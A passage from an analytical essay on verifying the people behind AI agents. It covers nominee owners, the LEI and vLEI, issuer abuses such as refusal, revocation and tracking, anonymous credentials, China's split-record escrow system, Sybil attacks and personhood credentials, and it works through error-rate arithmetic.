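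An AI agent could take the remote worker's place in these arrangements. A willing American could pass the passport and face checks, register the agent and hand over its private key. The register would then name a citizen of a country with good records, while the person giving the orders could be anywhere. The three men who pleaded guilty did not charge very much for their help, even though they risked prison.

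### The Legal Entity Identifier

Company names are ambiguous, and registers differ in how much they check. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for a single legal entity, helps with both problems. The two companies called "Stripe, Inc" would have different codes. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss nonprofit that the Financial Stability Board set up in 2014, oversees the organisations that issue the codes and publishes the data for free.

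Before issuing a code, the issuer compares the company's details with a reliable source, usually the local business register. The public record names this register and the company's number in it, and shows how well the details matched:

| Label in the LEI record | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fully corroborated | Public sources confirm the details that the company supplied |
| Partially corroborated | Public sources confirm only some of the details, or conflict |
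| Entity supplied only | The record relies largely on what the company supplied, because the issuer could not find confirmation elsewhere |

A relying party can therefore see that a register had no relevant information, which an ordinary credential may not show. The company must also renew its record each year, or the record's status changes to "lapsed".

GLEIF has also created a digital credential called the verifiable LEI, or vLEI. GLEIF is the trust anchor and authorises issuers, who check a company and its representatives and then give the company a signed credential. Further credentials can link named people to their roles in the company, such as director. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports that GLEIF now proposes using the system for payments by AI agents, to show who sent an agent, what it may do and for how long.

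For the pump order, a person authorised to act for Norvane might sign a statement allowing the agent to spend up to €50,000 on equipment until the end of the month. The seller's software would trace that person's authority back to GLEIF and look up Norvane's LEI record. Unlike a company name alone, this would stop an impostor from posing as an honest company without access to its keys. It would also make it hard for Norvane to deny having authorised an order within the limit.

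But a nominee director can sign the statement as easily as a real one. The label "fully corroborated" means the company's details match public sources, not that the director makes the decisions. LEI records do include parent companies that combine a subsidiary's accounts with their own. If individuals control the company and it has no such parent, the record can show this without naming them.

The labels can also mislead anyone who treats them as a score for honesty. A shell company can get the best label if its country has a good online register, and an honest trader may get the worst if the local register exists only on paper. The seller could respond to a weak label by asking Norvane for other evidence, but a strong label would not justify thirty days' credit.

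### Companies run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose companies that people would own and AIs would run. Their proposal depends on knowing who the owners are. An owner would give the company's digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. An act without the certificate would not legally count as the company's. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

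Arbel and colleagues want to connect each AI's actions to the people most able to control it. This works only if the identifiable owner is one of those people. It fails if a register accepts nominees, even when the certificate is genuine and the named owner exists. Their liability rule might even protect the nominee, who could argue that they had no way to prevent harm by an AI they never instructed, while the person who did instruct it would not appear in the record.

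Arbel and colleagues cite a US law that requires companies to report who owns them as a precedent for identifying owners, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. They also discuss the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki's worry that companies run by algorithms would move to the least regulated countries. They answer that governments could impose requirements at chokepoints, such as access to American markets and computing power. This might work against foreign companies, but the shell company experiments suggest that a fraudster could often get an anonymous company without leaving the United States.

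Lawmakers could make nominees fully liable for whatever their companies do. Some people would then refuse to lend their names, and the rest would charge more. But hidden owners would look for nominees with no savings to lose, so victims would still recover little.

A company can own property, so a victim can sue it without finding the person behind it. Arbel and colleagues argue that AIs need money and computing power to achieve their goals and will therefore protect a company that holds these resources. They expect badly run companies to lose their assets and disappear, leaving better-run ones. This is plausible for a company meant to operate for years, but one set up for a single fraud doesn't need to survive, and its hidden owner can move the money out before anyone sues.

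The law could close part of that gap by requiring each company to keep minimum assets or insurance while its certificate is valid. This is the best answer to the nominee problem because the money would be available even if the named owner were a straw. With a €50,000 reserve, a company like Norvane could cover the seller's €40,000 loss. If its agents placed the same order with ten sellers on one day, the losses would total €400,000 and each seller would recover only 12.5% from the reserve. The required reserve would therefore have to rise with the company's unpaid orders, and someone would have to track those across sellers. The requirement would also cost honest small companies money they may not have. Still, it would help victims more than a verified owner's name, which a hidden operator may be able to rent for a few thousand dollars.

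## When the issuer endangers the person identified

An issuer can also harm honest principals. Once someone's agent depends on a credential, the issuer can refuse to renew it, revoke it early, track where the holder uses it, or disclose the holder's identity. A remedy for one of these powers may not limit the others. For example, an issuer that cannot see where people use its credentials can still refuse to renew them.

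### Refusal: Belarusians abroad

On 4 September 2023, President Lukashenko signed a decree that stopped Belarusian embassies and consulates from issuing, replacing or extending passports. It took effect three days later, according to Interfax's *Belarussian embassies to stop issuing passports to citizens residing abroad* (2023). Citizens abroad who need a new passport now have to return to Belarus. AP's *Belarus bans citizens from renewing passports abroad* (2023) estimated that 200,000 to 300,000 people had left in the previous three years, after a harsh crackdown on protests over a disputed election. Human Rights Watch's *Belarus* (2023) warned that exiles who went back for their papers risked politically motivated prosecution.

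Poland and Lithuania, where many Belarusian exiles live, can issue travel documents to foreign residents who cannot get a passport from home. Applicants generally need a legal right to stay and must explain why they cannot get a home passport. The host country usually takes the holder's name from older Belarusian papers, so the document is harder to get for someone who has lost them. The exiled opposition presented its own passport design in 2023, but no country recognised it for travel at the time.

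An exile's AI agent would keep working until its registrar asked for a valid passport. The exile would then have to go home, lose the agent, or find a registrar that accepts a host country's document. Viasna's *UN experts* (2023) reports that the decree also limits consular help with powers of attorney for property deals in Belarus. A power of attorney lets a person act for someone else, much as a signed delegation lets an AI agent do so. A government that obstructs powers of attorney could just as easily refuse to honour signed delegations to AI agents.

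### Revocation: the domain queer.af

The social network Mastodon consists of separately run servers, one of which used the address queer.af. The .af ending belongs to Afghanistan. In early 2024 the country's registry, by then under Taliban control, suspended the address about two months before it was due for renewal, according to 404 Media's *Taliban Shuts Down Queer.af Domain, Breaking Mastodon Instance* (2024).

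The administrators had already decided to leave, partly because of the Taliban's treatment of queer Afghans. We Distribute's *Queer.af is Shutting Down, Due to Taliban* (2024) reported that the administrators had advised users to move before the server closed on 12 April. The suspension therefore took away the time users had left to move. A Mastodon server cannot easily switch to a new address, because other servers identify its users by the old one.

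An agent that relies on a domain name for its identity could lose the name in the same way. Other agents could then no longer find it or fetch its keys, and any reputation it had built by paying its bills would remain tied to a name it could not use. A principal can reduce this risk by choosing a domain ending run from a safer country. But that choice can become dangerous later, as it did for queer.af, which was already in use when the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021.

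### Surveillance: credentials that phone home

Some digital credentials contact their issuer when someone checks them. In June 2025 more than 80 organisations and experts signed the "No Phone Home" statement against this design, according to ACLU's *Digital Identity Leaders and Privacy Experts Sound the Alarm* (2025). The signatories wanted identity systems to have no technical means of tracking when or where people use them. The statement's opening paragraph, reproduced by Commsrisk, says that if the capability exists, even inactively, "it will eventually be used".

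Much of the argument concerned the international standard for mobile driving licences. Under an option called *server retrieval*, whoever checks a licence gets its data from the issuer's server instead of the holder's phone, so the issuer learns who asked and when. The association of North American licensing authorities has prohibited the option, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Nearly 100 Experts Are Saying "No Phone Home"*. Looker (2025) supported the statement's aim but complained that some critics misrepresented how the licences work. Biometric Update's *No Phone Home* reported that Germany's government later faced questions about server retrieval in its version of the EU wallet.

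A relying party still needs to know whether an issuer has revoked a credential. If it asks the issuer about that one credential, which is called phoning home, the issuer learns where the holder is using it. The relying party can instead download a *status list*, which covers many credentials. Blockchain Commons quotes Manu Sporny, an editor of the main standard for digital credentials, as saying that this is not nearly as bad as phoning home. The World Wide Web Consortium's format gives each credential one bit in a list of at least 131,072, so the issuer learns only that someone checked one of them. But a hostile issuer could put a dissident's credential on a list by itself, and every download of that list would then reveal that the credential was being used.

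An issuer can also trace people by combining its records with those of relying parties. EU law forbids wallet issuers from tracking users without permission. However, He et al. point out that credentials in the planned formats carry the same issuer signature each time the holder shows them. An issuer that obtained a shop's records could recognise its own signature and identify the customer.

Agents make this kind of tracking more revealing. A person might show a driving licence a few times a month, whereas an agent that presents a credential 200 times a day would leave 73,000 records a year. The records may also show what the person was trying to do. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller requesting a flight to a job interview that their employer must not find out about.

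### Handing over the record: Afghanistan

The Taliban entered Kabul in August 2021 and took over the ministries and many of their records. The previous government and its foreign backers had spent years collecting fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from Afghans. That month, MIT Technology Review reported that one payroll system held about half a million records on soldiers and police. Each record included at least 40 pieces of information, including the names of relatives and of two elders who had vouched for the recruit.

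Officials had built that system partly to stop commanders from collecting pay for soldiers who did not exist. The details it gathered for this purpose could later endanger the people it recorded. It remains unclear how much of the data the Taliban could read, or how often they used it to find former opponents. But former soldiers could not know whether a fingerprint check would identify them, and they could not change their fingerprints.

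A registry of agents would create a similar danger. A journalist might register an agent while a government that respects the press is in power, use it to contact sources, and be exposed by the next government. The registry could delete its copies of passports and face images after checking them, which would leave less for a hostile government to find but would also give honest investigators less to work with.

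### Proving a fact without giving a name

In 1985 the cryptographer David Chaum argued that a payment system could prevent abuse without identifying everyone who used it. In 2001 Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya developed the idea into a practical form of *anonymous credential*, whose holder proves that they have the issuer's signature without showing it. The holder of an ordinary credential shows the signature, which works like a serial number because it is the same every time.

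This is a zero-knowledge proof, like those in the Binding Agent ID scheme. In a simple version, the holder proves that they know a secret number, here 7. The public value is the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23, which is 13. The check goes as follows:

1. The holder picks a random number, 5, and computes 2⁵ = 32. They send the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 9.
2. The checker sends back a random challenge, 3.
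3. The holder computes 5 + 3 × 7 = 26 and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 4.
4. The checker computes 2⁴ = 16 and compares it with 9 × 13³ = 19,773, which also leaves 16 after division by 23.

The divisor in step 3 is 11 because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat in a cycle of 11. The random 5 hides the secret, since any secret could produce the answer 4 with a suitable random number. Someone who doesn't know the secret can pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. The chance of doing so is one in 11 here and negligible with the huge numbers real systems use.

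Anonymous credentials extend this method to longer statements, such as "I have an issuer's signature on a record that gives my age as over 18". Each proof uses new random numbers, so neither the issuer nor the relying parties can tell from the proofs alone that two proofs came from the same person. An agent could use an anonymous credential to show that its principal is a registered company without revealing which one.

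### Proofs from a passport chip

A hostile passport office has no reason to issue anonymous credentials, but zk-creds, a design Michael Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2022, makes them from existing documents without the issuer's help. The holder's phone reads the passport chip and proves that a new private credential matches data signed by the state. The credential then goes on a public list, which can use a hash tree like those in certificate logs. Later, the phone can prove that its holder is over 18 and has a credential on the list, without revealing which one. In the researchers' test, an age check took less than 150 milliseconds.

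The passport office takes no part in these checks, so it cannot use them to watch the holder. The method may also reduce the harm when a government refuses to renew a passport. The signature on a Belarusian passport's chip remains after the passport expires, so a registrar that accepts expired passports could accept a proof based on one. This doesn't help someone who never had a passport.

The simplest way for a service to allow only one account per person is to use a tag, a digest of the passport data and the service's name, because the same passport always produces the same tag. But the state keeps a copy of the passport data. A state with ten million passports on file could compute all ten million tags and see which one matched an account. Adding a secret chosen by the holder to the digest would prevent this, but the holder could then open another account with a different secret, unless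 someone kept track of which passports had already enrolled. The state could also use its copy to enrol in a citizen's name, unless the service required proof that the original chip was present.

Anonymity can also protect a false identity. The passport of Victor Muller Ferreira, the Brazilian identity used by a Russian spy, would have produced a valid anonymous proof, so investigators would have had no name to look up in the birth registers.

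### China's split-record system

Anonymous credentials alone would leave the seller in Lisbon with nobody to sue for the €40,000. *Identity escrow* is a compromise that hides the link between an agent and its principal until set conditions justify revealing it. Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank named the idea in 1998. The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe applies it to agents by having two government bodies each hold part of the link.

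Enrolment begins with an identity check, which each person completes once:

1. The person opens an app from the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The app sends them to the identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.
2. The ministry checks who they are, including with a live image of their face.
3. The ministry sends the Center a confirmation and a reference number. This number is always the same for that person's dealings with the Center, but any other organisation would receive a different one.
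4. The Center gives the person a digital identifier without learning their name.

The person then links each agent separately:

1. They install the Center's connector, a piece of software, on their own computer, phone or cloud service, and link it to their identifier.
2. The agent's public key goes to the Center, while the private key stays with the agent.
3. The Center issues a credential stating that the agent belongs to a verified principal. The credential contains neither the name nor the reference number.

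The agent also gets a public address, similar to an email address, from CNNIC, the internet registry whose web certificates Google and Mozilla stopped trusting in 2015. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it makes a fresh proof from its credential, and the service keeps a record. Companies enrol through the market regulator's database instead of the police service.

| Body | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
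|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the legal name | Which agents the person has |
| State Information Center | The reference number, the person's identifier, and their agents' keys and addresses | The legal name |
| CNNIC | The agent's address, its current location online and its public key | The reference number and the legal name |
| A service the agent calls | The agent's address and its past calls | Who the principal is |

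To trace an agent, a legal authority first orders the Center to hand over the reference number behind it, then orders the ministry to identify the person with that number. Only the authority ever learns both which number is behind the agent and whose number it is. A victim cannot start this process privately and has to persuade the authorities to do it.

### How much the split protects

The split offers real protection against thieves, curious employees and businesses, because the Center's records don't include names and anyone trying to match a name to an agent would also need the records of the ministry's service. But the reference numbers are permanent, so someone who steals one set of records can still use it if they get the other set years later. Suppose each body had a 2% chance a year of having its records stolen, and the thefts were independent. The chance of both thefts happening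 in the same year would be 0.04%. Over ten years, each body would have an 18% chance of at least one theft, and the chance that both sets had been stolen would be about 3%.

The same government could give orders to both bodies. He and colleagues state that "a state empowered to compel both agencies can re-identify", and that Chinese authorities can lawfully do so. The system has no technical control that blocks an improper request, and it does not notify the person identified. Each body may log its own step, but nobody can combine the logs into a full history of traces without also learning the identities.

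He and colleagues stress that the two bodies report to different parts of government. But when the police investigate an agent, one of the two bodies they have to approach belongs to the police's own ministry, so the second order is a weaker check than "separately compelled" suggests.

The system also gives the state the other three powers. People who fail the face check cannot enrol, and facial recognition fails more often for some groups than others. The Center can block all of a person's agents, without learning who the person is, when authorised agencies formally request it. He and colleagues call this a "pseudonymous kill switch" and say that nobody has settled which agencies may request it or how a blocked person can appeal. The Center can also see which agents belong to the same unnamed person. How closely it can watch them depends partly on how services learn of revocations, because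 a service that checked with the Center at every call would reveal every use to it.

The system may also fail to catch a dishonest principal. A straw person who passes the face check once can link any number of agents. Agents that start helpers through the same connector share a key with them, so a signature cannot show which one acted. Enrolment is voluntary, so a dishonest operator can also choose not to enrol and use services that don't require a credential.

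Nearly everything known publicly about the system comes from people with a stake in it. The paper's first author founded and heads Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that runs it. The other authors work for the State Information Center, CNNIC and the organisation database. They disclose these interests, are unusually frank about the system's weaknesses, and acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce or test it.

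### Whether it launched on time

He and colleagues expected a public launch between July and September 2026. They promised to report how many agents people had linked and how often authorities had used the trace. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation of a launch and no published figures on either measure.

Two other Chinese schemes did make progress that autumn. On 18 September the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, began a trial of its agent identity network in Xiamen. It had already started one in Beijing, according to Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reported that the network had opened to the public.

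In October CNNIC and the technology company Alibaba Cloud announced a platform that gives agents identities based on domain names, two kinds of certificate and a public log. It was already available on Alibaba Cloud's website, according to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026). It resembles the Agent Name Service more than the split-record system. Neither scheme appears to involve the police identity service or the State Information Center, so neither launch shows that the split-record system is running.

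### User control, state escrow and threshold cryptography

He and colleagues compare their system with two alternatives. Under user control, as in the EU's wallet, the principal decides what to reveal each time. Under threshold cryptography, several trustees each hold part of a key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to reveal a name.

A key can be split in this way using a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 5. Someone draws the line *y* = 5 + 3*x* and gives three trustees one point each: (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two trustees can draw the line through their points and read off its value at *x* = 0, which is 5. One trustee alone learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a line that passes through that trustee's point. Real systems do the same arithmetic with remainders and very large numbers, and use curves when more than two trustees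 are needed to recover the key.

| Design | Who can reveal the principal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User control | The principal | A dishonest principal can refuse |
| State escrow | An authority that can compel both bodies | A hostile state can compel both |
| Threshold cryptography | Any group of trustees that reaches the minimum | The trustees may all answer to one state |

He et al. concede that threshold cryptography resists abuse best. They object that it requires many institutions to manage keys, that legitimate traces fail if too few trustees respond, and that a government would probably appoint the trustees anyway. They also say adopting it would have meant rebuilding China's national identity service.

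The benefit of a threshold depends on how independent the trustees are. Suppose three of five trustees must agree to reveal a name, and each has a 10% chance of giving in to an improper demand. If the trustees decide independently, the chance that at least three give in is about 0.9%. If all five obey the same government, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single trustee. Trustees in several countries would be more independent, but they would slow down honest investigations and would need laws that let them answer requests from abroad.

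He and colleagues may also overstate how weak user control is. If a principal refuses to give a name, the seller can refuse to ship, and a company that reveals its name before ordering cannot withdraw that name afterwards. User control fails mainly when a service accepts an anonymous agent and discovers the harm later.

### Testing the rule for choosing

He and colleagues choose between the designs by asking who poses the greater threat to the principal. They favour state escrow if the threat is companies that exploit personal data and user control if it is the state, though their answer can change if the agent's actions have serious legal consequences. They say not to deploy escrow at all unless someone can show that courts restrain the authority that opens the records.

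The rule works reasonably well for a small business in a country with reliable courts, where the business may mainly want to hide its identity from the platforms it uses. It also correctly rules out an escrow run by Belarus for a Belarusian exile. But the user control it recommends instead would be of little use if the exile's wallet needed a credential that Belarus refused to renew, because the rule is about who can see an identity and barely covers who can get one.

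A more serious problem is that the rule covers only a country's current institutions, while records can outlast a government. Someone who applied the rule in Kabul in 2019 might have worried more about fraud and data theft than about the state, and approved a registry that the Taliban would inherit two years later. The rule should also account for who might control the records during the principal's lifetime, and whether an honest government could destroy them in time.

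He and colleagues decline to say whether China passes their test, because that would require a legal analysis outside their expertise. But their own rule requires someone to show that courts restrain the authorities before escrow goes ahead. There is reason to doubt that Chinese courts do, since in 2017 the head of China's highest court publicly told judges to resist Western ideas of judicial independence. Unless someone shows that Chinese courts can stop an improper trace, the paper's rule counts against deploying its system there.

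### Whether agent identity will split

He and his colleagues predict that the agent economy will divide between countries with and without the rule of law. They reason that a country with strong courts must not honour tracing requests from a country without them, unless the requests meet the first country's standards of due process. They propose to test the prediction by looking at which countries sign agreements to recognise each other's agent identities.

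The current lack of such agreements is weak evidence for the prediction, because countries with strong courts haven't signed them with each other either. There was still no international consensus on managing agent identities when China released its GB/Z 185 standards in June 2026, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026).

The division may also follow trade or political alliances. The first application to do real business on the Xiamen network traces goods from the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia. These countries' courts differ widely in independence. One trial application is weak evidence, but it suggests that some governments will connect their systems for commercial reasons first.

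The prediction also treats accepting a foreign credential and helping a foreign government trace someone as a single decision, though countries can do one without the other. Belarus and Iran share passport certificates through the same directory as many democracies, and a democracy can check an Iranian passport's signature without helping Iran find a dissident. Countries can also help with some tracing requests and refuse others. The United States and China, for example, signed an agreement in 2000 on legal assistance in criminal cases that lets each refuse particular requests.

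It therefore seems more likely that credentials will work across borders fairly freely, while tracing the principal behind an agent will still require a case-by-case decision. A seller in Lisbon might be able to confirm immediately that a Chinese agent has a verified principal, but would still need a Chinese authority's help to learn the principal's name.

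## Combining several weak proofs of identity

If no issuer is reliable on its own, a relying party can ask for proofs from several and accept an applicant only if the proofs agree. The seller in Lisbon could have asked Norvane's director for both a passport and a tax record, so an impostor would have had to fool two offices instead of one. The second proof adds much protection only if the two offices make their mistakes independently.

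### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a passport office and a tax office each accept 5% of the impostors who apply. If their errors are independent, fooling one office makes it no easier to fool the other. An impostor then fools both 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or about once in 400 attempts.

Now suppose that both offices look applicants up in the same birth register, and that forgers manage to get a false birth into it 3% of the time. Both offices accept every forger who succeeds. To reach 5% overall, each must also accept about 2.06% of the forgers who fail, because 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0206 = 0.05. The chance of fooling both is

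0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0206² ≈ 0.0304

or about 3%. That is twelve times the figure for independent offices, and not much better than the 5% for a single office.

More generally, let *p* be the share of impostors that each issuer accepts, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the issuers always err together. Both accept an impostor with probability

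*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

The shared register corresponds to an *r* of about 0.59, but even an *r* of 0.1 would raise the joint error from 0.25% to 0.73%. So a relying party that knows only each issuer's error rate can't tell how well the combination works.

Requiring more documents also excludes more honest people. If 20% of them lack a passport, 20% lack a tax record and the gaps are independent, requiring both excludes 36%. Accepting any two of three such documents excludes only about 10%. The table compares several rules, assuming that every proof has the same error rate and that the same share of honest people lack each one.

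| Rule | Impostors accepted if all errors are independent | Impostors accepted if state documents share the register | Honest people excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Both of two documents | 0.25% | 3.0% | 36% |
| Any two of three documents | 0.7% | 3.1% | 10% |
| Any one of three documents | 14% | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| One proof from outside the state, plus either of two state documents | 0.5% | 0.35% | 23% |

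Only the rule in the last row keeps impostors below 1% when state documents share a register. It works because the outside proof doesn't depend on the register, but it excludes more than twice as many honest people as the rule that accepts any two of three proofs.

Gaps in honest people's documents may not be independent either, since someone who fled a war may have lost everything at once. If 15% of people have none of the three documents and the remaining gaps are independent, accepting any two of three excludes 16% of people, rather than the 10% it would exclude if all gaps were independent. The flexible rule only helps people who are missing one document.

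### What Douceur proved

A fraudster who can't fool several issuers might be able to create their own. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which gave the attack its name, explains why this is hard to prevent. It models a network whose members know each other only through messages. Each honest member presents one identity, but a dishonest member may present many. Messages always arrive, and everyone can use digital signatures. These conditions favour the defender, so an attack that works here should also work in a real network.

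With no trusted authority, a member can test newcomers directly or accept them on the word of others. A direct test might ask each newcomer to solve a puzzle that takes up all of a basic computer's power for a minute. Douceur proves four results:

- An attacker with 1,000 times the power of a basic computer can pass as at least 1,000 newcomers.
- If the tests take place at different times, one attacker can reuse the same computer and present any number of identities.
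- If members accept anyone for whom *q* accepted identities vouch, then *q* colluding attackers can vouch for any number of fakes. A smaller group can do the same if it has enough computing power to obtain *q* identities first.
- If honest members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, a single attacker with a basic computer can present a different identity to each group of *q* members. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, the attacker obtains 100 identities.

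A network without an authority can therefore prevent the attack only if its members have nearly equal resources, test all newcomers at the same moment, and require more vouchers than there are dishonest members. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network.

The result about vouching also applies to issuers. If anyone may become an issuer and a website requires three to agree, a fraudster can set up all three. The website can prevent this by accepting only issuers on a fixed list, but then whoever writes the list is the trusted authority. Douceur points out that such authorities are easy to overlook. For example, a system that tells computers apart by their internet addresses relies on the body that allocates the addresses.

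Combining issuers can still help if the relying party already knows they are separate. If the relying party requires two of three issuers to agree, one dishonest issuer can't get a fake identity accepted alone, but two together can get any number accepted. Each issuer must still make sure that nobody enrols twice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for this, and that in practice it takes a manual or in-person check.

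Some recent designs for AI agents leave the same gap. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, assume that people and agents can prove control of their identifiers "without a central issuing service". Anyone can do this by generating a pair of keys, but one person can generate many pairs, so proving control of an identifier doesn't show that a different person is behind each one.

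Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose checking an agent's model, its behaviour, its keys and the person who delegated authority to it (the principal). Only the last check concerns the principal, so strong evidence from the other three doesn't establish who that person is. For this last check, the design accepts existing identifiers such as email addresses. Someone with 1,000 email addresses could therefore pose as 1,000 principals unless the service asked for something scarcer.

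### One credential per person

A *personhood credential* shows that its issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes having several issuers, so that nobody has to depend on just one. Holders could use their credentials without revealing their names. Each person could get only one from each issuer, which would limit how many people they could pose as.

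These issuers serve as alternatives, so they don't check one another. If a website accepts credentials from any of three, one person can open three accounts, and an impostor has to fool only the weakest issuer. Adler and colleagues suggest that websites could choose issuers whose eligibility rules don't overlap, such as two states that each serve only their own residents. This makes it hard for one person to hold both credentials and open duplicate accounts, but the website then can't check one issuer against the other by asking people for both.

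Whether the issuers' errors are independent depends on how they enrol people. Adler and colleagues describe enrolment by government documents, biometrics and vouching. Two companies that enrol people from passports will both repeat the same passport office's mistakes. An issuer could also exploit a weakness in its own system to create false credentials, and a hostile government might stop dissidents from enrolling.

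A personhood credential could let a website recognise that several AI agents have the same principal, and suspend that principal if one of the agents did harm. But Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a victim who wants to sue must be able to identify the principal, which the credential alone does not make possible.

The largest scheme of this kind is World, formerly Worldcoin, which had 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, and software checks whether they have enrolled before. The resulting credential, World ID, doesn't rely on birth records, so a forged birth certificate would not help someone enrol twice.

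World now wants to connect its credential to agents. Its foundation raised $52.5 million to bring World ID to organisations, consumers and AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). In October 2026 World made its app available in more than 150 countries and outlined possible checks for agents acting on a person's behalf. But "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). The same month, World launched tools for banks that include agent verification, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026).

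Checking for duplicates gets harder as a scheme grows, because the software has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If it wrongly matches two different people with probability *f*, and *N* people have enrolled, the chance that it wrongly rejects an honest newcomer is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

With 6 million people enrolled, the system would reject 0.6% of honest newcomers at a rate of one false match per billion comparisons, and 45% at one per 10 million. The operator could require a closer match before rejecting anyone, but more people could then enrol twice.

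World ID's errors mostly don't depend on the state's records, but World's own staff and suppliers could corrupt it. Adler and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily rule out a hidden back door in the Orb, even though its makers have published the designs. *SoK: The Ghost Trilemma* (2023) questions whether the scheme can deliver the fairness and privacy it promises. In 2024, regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting data there on privacy grounds, and a hostile government could do the same to stop its opponents from enrolling.

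World ID and a national number could make up for each other's weaknesses. The foreigner accused of obtaining 19 Libyan national numbers could not have used them to open 19 accounts if each account had also required a different World ID. But a fraudster could still pay 18 other people to enrol and hand over their credentials.

### Accounts that people already have

Many people without good identity documents have used the same phone number or payment account for years. Adler and colleagues consider phone numbers and cards weak evidence that two customers are different people, because anyone can get virtual ones. They cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million in 2022. This range is too wide to show much about how common fake accounts are.

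A phone number with a long history is better evidence than a new one, but someone can let 1,000 numbers age at the same time. The cost of keeping each number active deters them. At $5 a month each, 1,000 numbers would cost $60,000 a year, which would put off a petty thief but not a government. Fraudsters can also get an old number by buying it from its owner, stealing it, or bribing an employee of the phone company.

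Phone and bank histories often depend on state records. Many countries require official identification to buy a SIM card, and banks usually require it to open an account. If a fraudster used the same false identity card for both, ten years of phone bills and bank statements would show that someone had used the name, but not that the name was real.

CanDID builds credentials from existing accounts. Maram, Malvai and colleagues, in *CanDID* (2021), describe a system in which a committee of computers does the checking:

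1. The user logs in to a website, such as that of the US Social Security Administration, and proves to the committee what the page contains without revealing it.
2. The user does the same with an account on another website, such as a rent portal that shows their address.
3. The user proves that the names on the two accounts match closely.
4. The committee converts the user's national number into a code, using a secret key that no single member holds, and checks whether anyone has already enrolled with that code.
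5. If nobody has, the committee signs a credential.

Whenever proofs are combined, they may belong to different people. Without the name check, a fraudster could combine their own account with a cheap stolen one. Credentials that hide the holder's name make this harder to detect, so the holder needs a way to prove that the names match, which CanDID provides.

In tests with a committee of four, issuing a credential took about 19 seconds with one method and 2.4 seconds with another that relies on secure hardware. The slower method also needed nearly eight minutes of preparation on a home internet connection. The researchers estimate that an optional check against a sanctions list would add about 25 minutes. These figures show that the system is practical, but they don't measure how many impostors it would accept.

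CanDID is designed to remain secure as long as fewer than a third of the committee's members are corrupt, so a committee of four can tolerate one corrupt member. But the committee can't tell whether the state has given one person several national numbers. Someone with 19 numbers could get 19 credentials, even if every member were honest.

Maram and colleagues suggest asking for several accounts to support each claim. A thief would then have to break into more of the victim's accounts, but a fraudster who had opened all of an invented person's accounts could log in to each one.

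### People who vouch

A community can vouch for someone without consulting state records. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, review systems that establish identity through human judgements such as voting and vouching. They argue that most digital identity schemes avoid the question "Who verifies the verifier?" by falling back on national identity offices and customer checks. BrightID and Proof of Humanity try to do without such offices. They rely on social connections and vouching, according to *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study that shares its main title with Adler and colleagues' paper. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022.

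Neighbours can often confirm that someone exists, but they can't easily tell whether that person has enrolled elsewhere. Someone known by one name in their home village and another in the city could get two credentials. Trade references have a similar weakness. If Norvane had offered the seller three satisfied suppliers as references, the same fraudster might have owned all three.

A scheme can limit how many fakes a group creates by limiting how often each member may vouch. Suppose that each newcomer needs *q* vouchers and that each member may vouch at most *v* times. If *F* colluding members create as many fakes as possible, and the fakes vouch too, the group can reach a total of *T* identities. Creating *T* − *F* fakes takes *q*(*T* − *F*) vouches, and the group has at most *vT*, so when *v* is less than *q*,

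*T* ≤ *qF* / (*q* − *v*)

If each newcomer needs four vouchers and each member can vouch only twice, ten colluders can reach at most 20 identities, including their own. The same rule also stops an honest village of 500 members from growing beyond 1,000. If each member can vouch four times, both the village and the colluders' supply of fake identities can keep growing.

Organisers can also hold meetings in many places at the same moment and give each attendee one token. This comes close to meeting two of Douceur's conditions, because each person has only one body and the organisers check everyone at once. However, it does not establish anyone's name, and people have to keep attending. *SoK: The Ghost Trilemma* notes that some people could collect several tokens by travelling across time zones.

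Vouchers may lie for money, make honest mistakes or give in to threats, and the same paper describes coercion as hard to prevent by technical means. Their errors aren't always independent of the state's records either. Yemeni courts rely on witnesses to establish unregistered births, so if the same witnesses also vouch for someone at a bank, a single false story counts as two proofs.

### When a state supplies every proof

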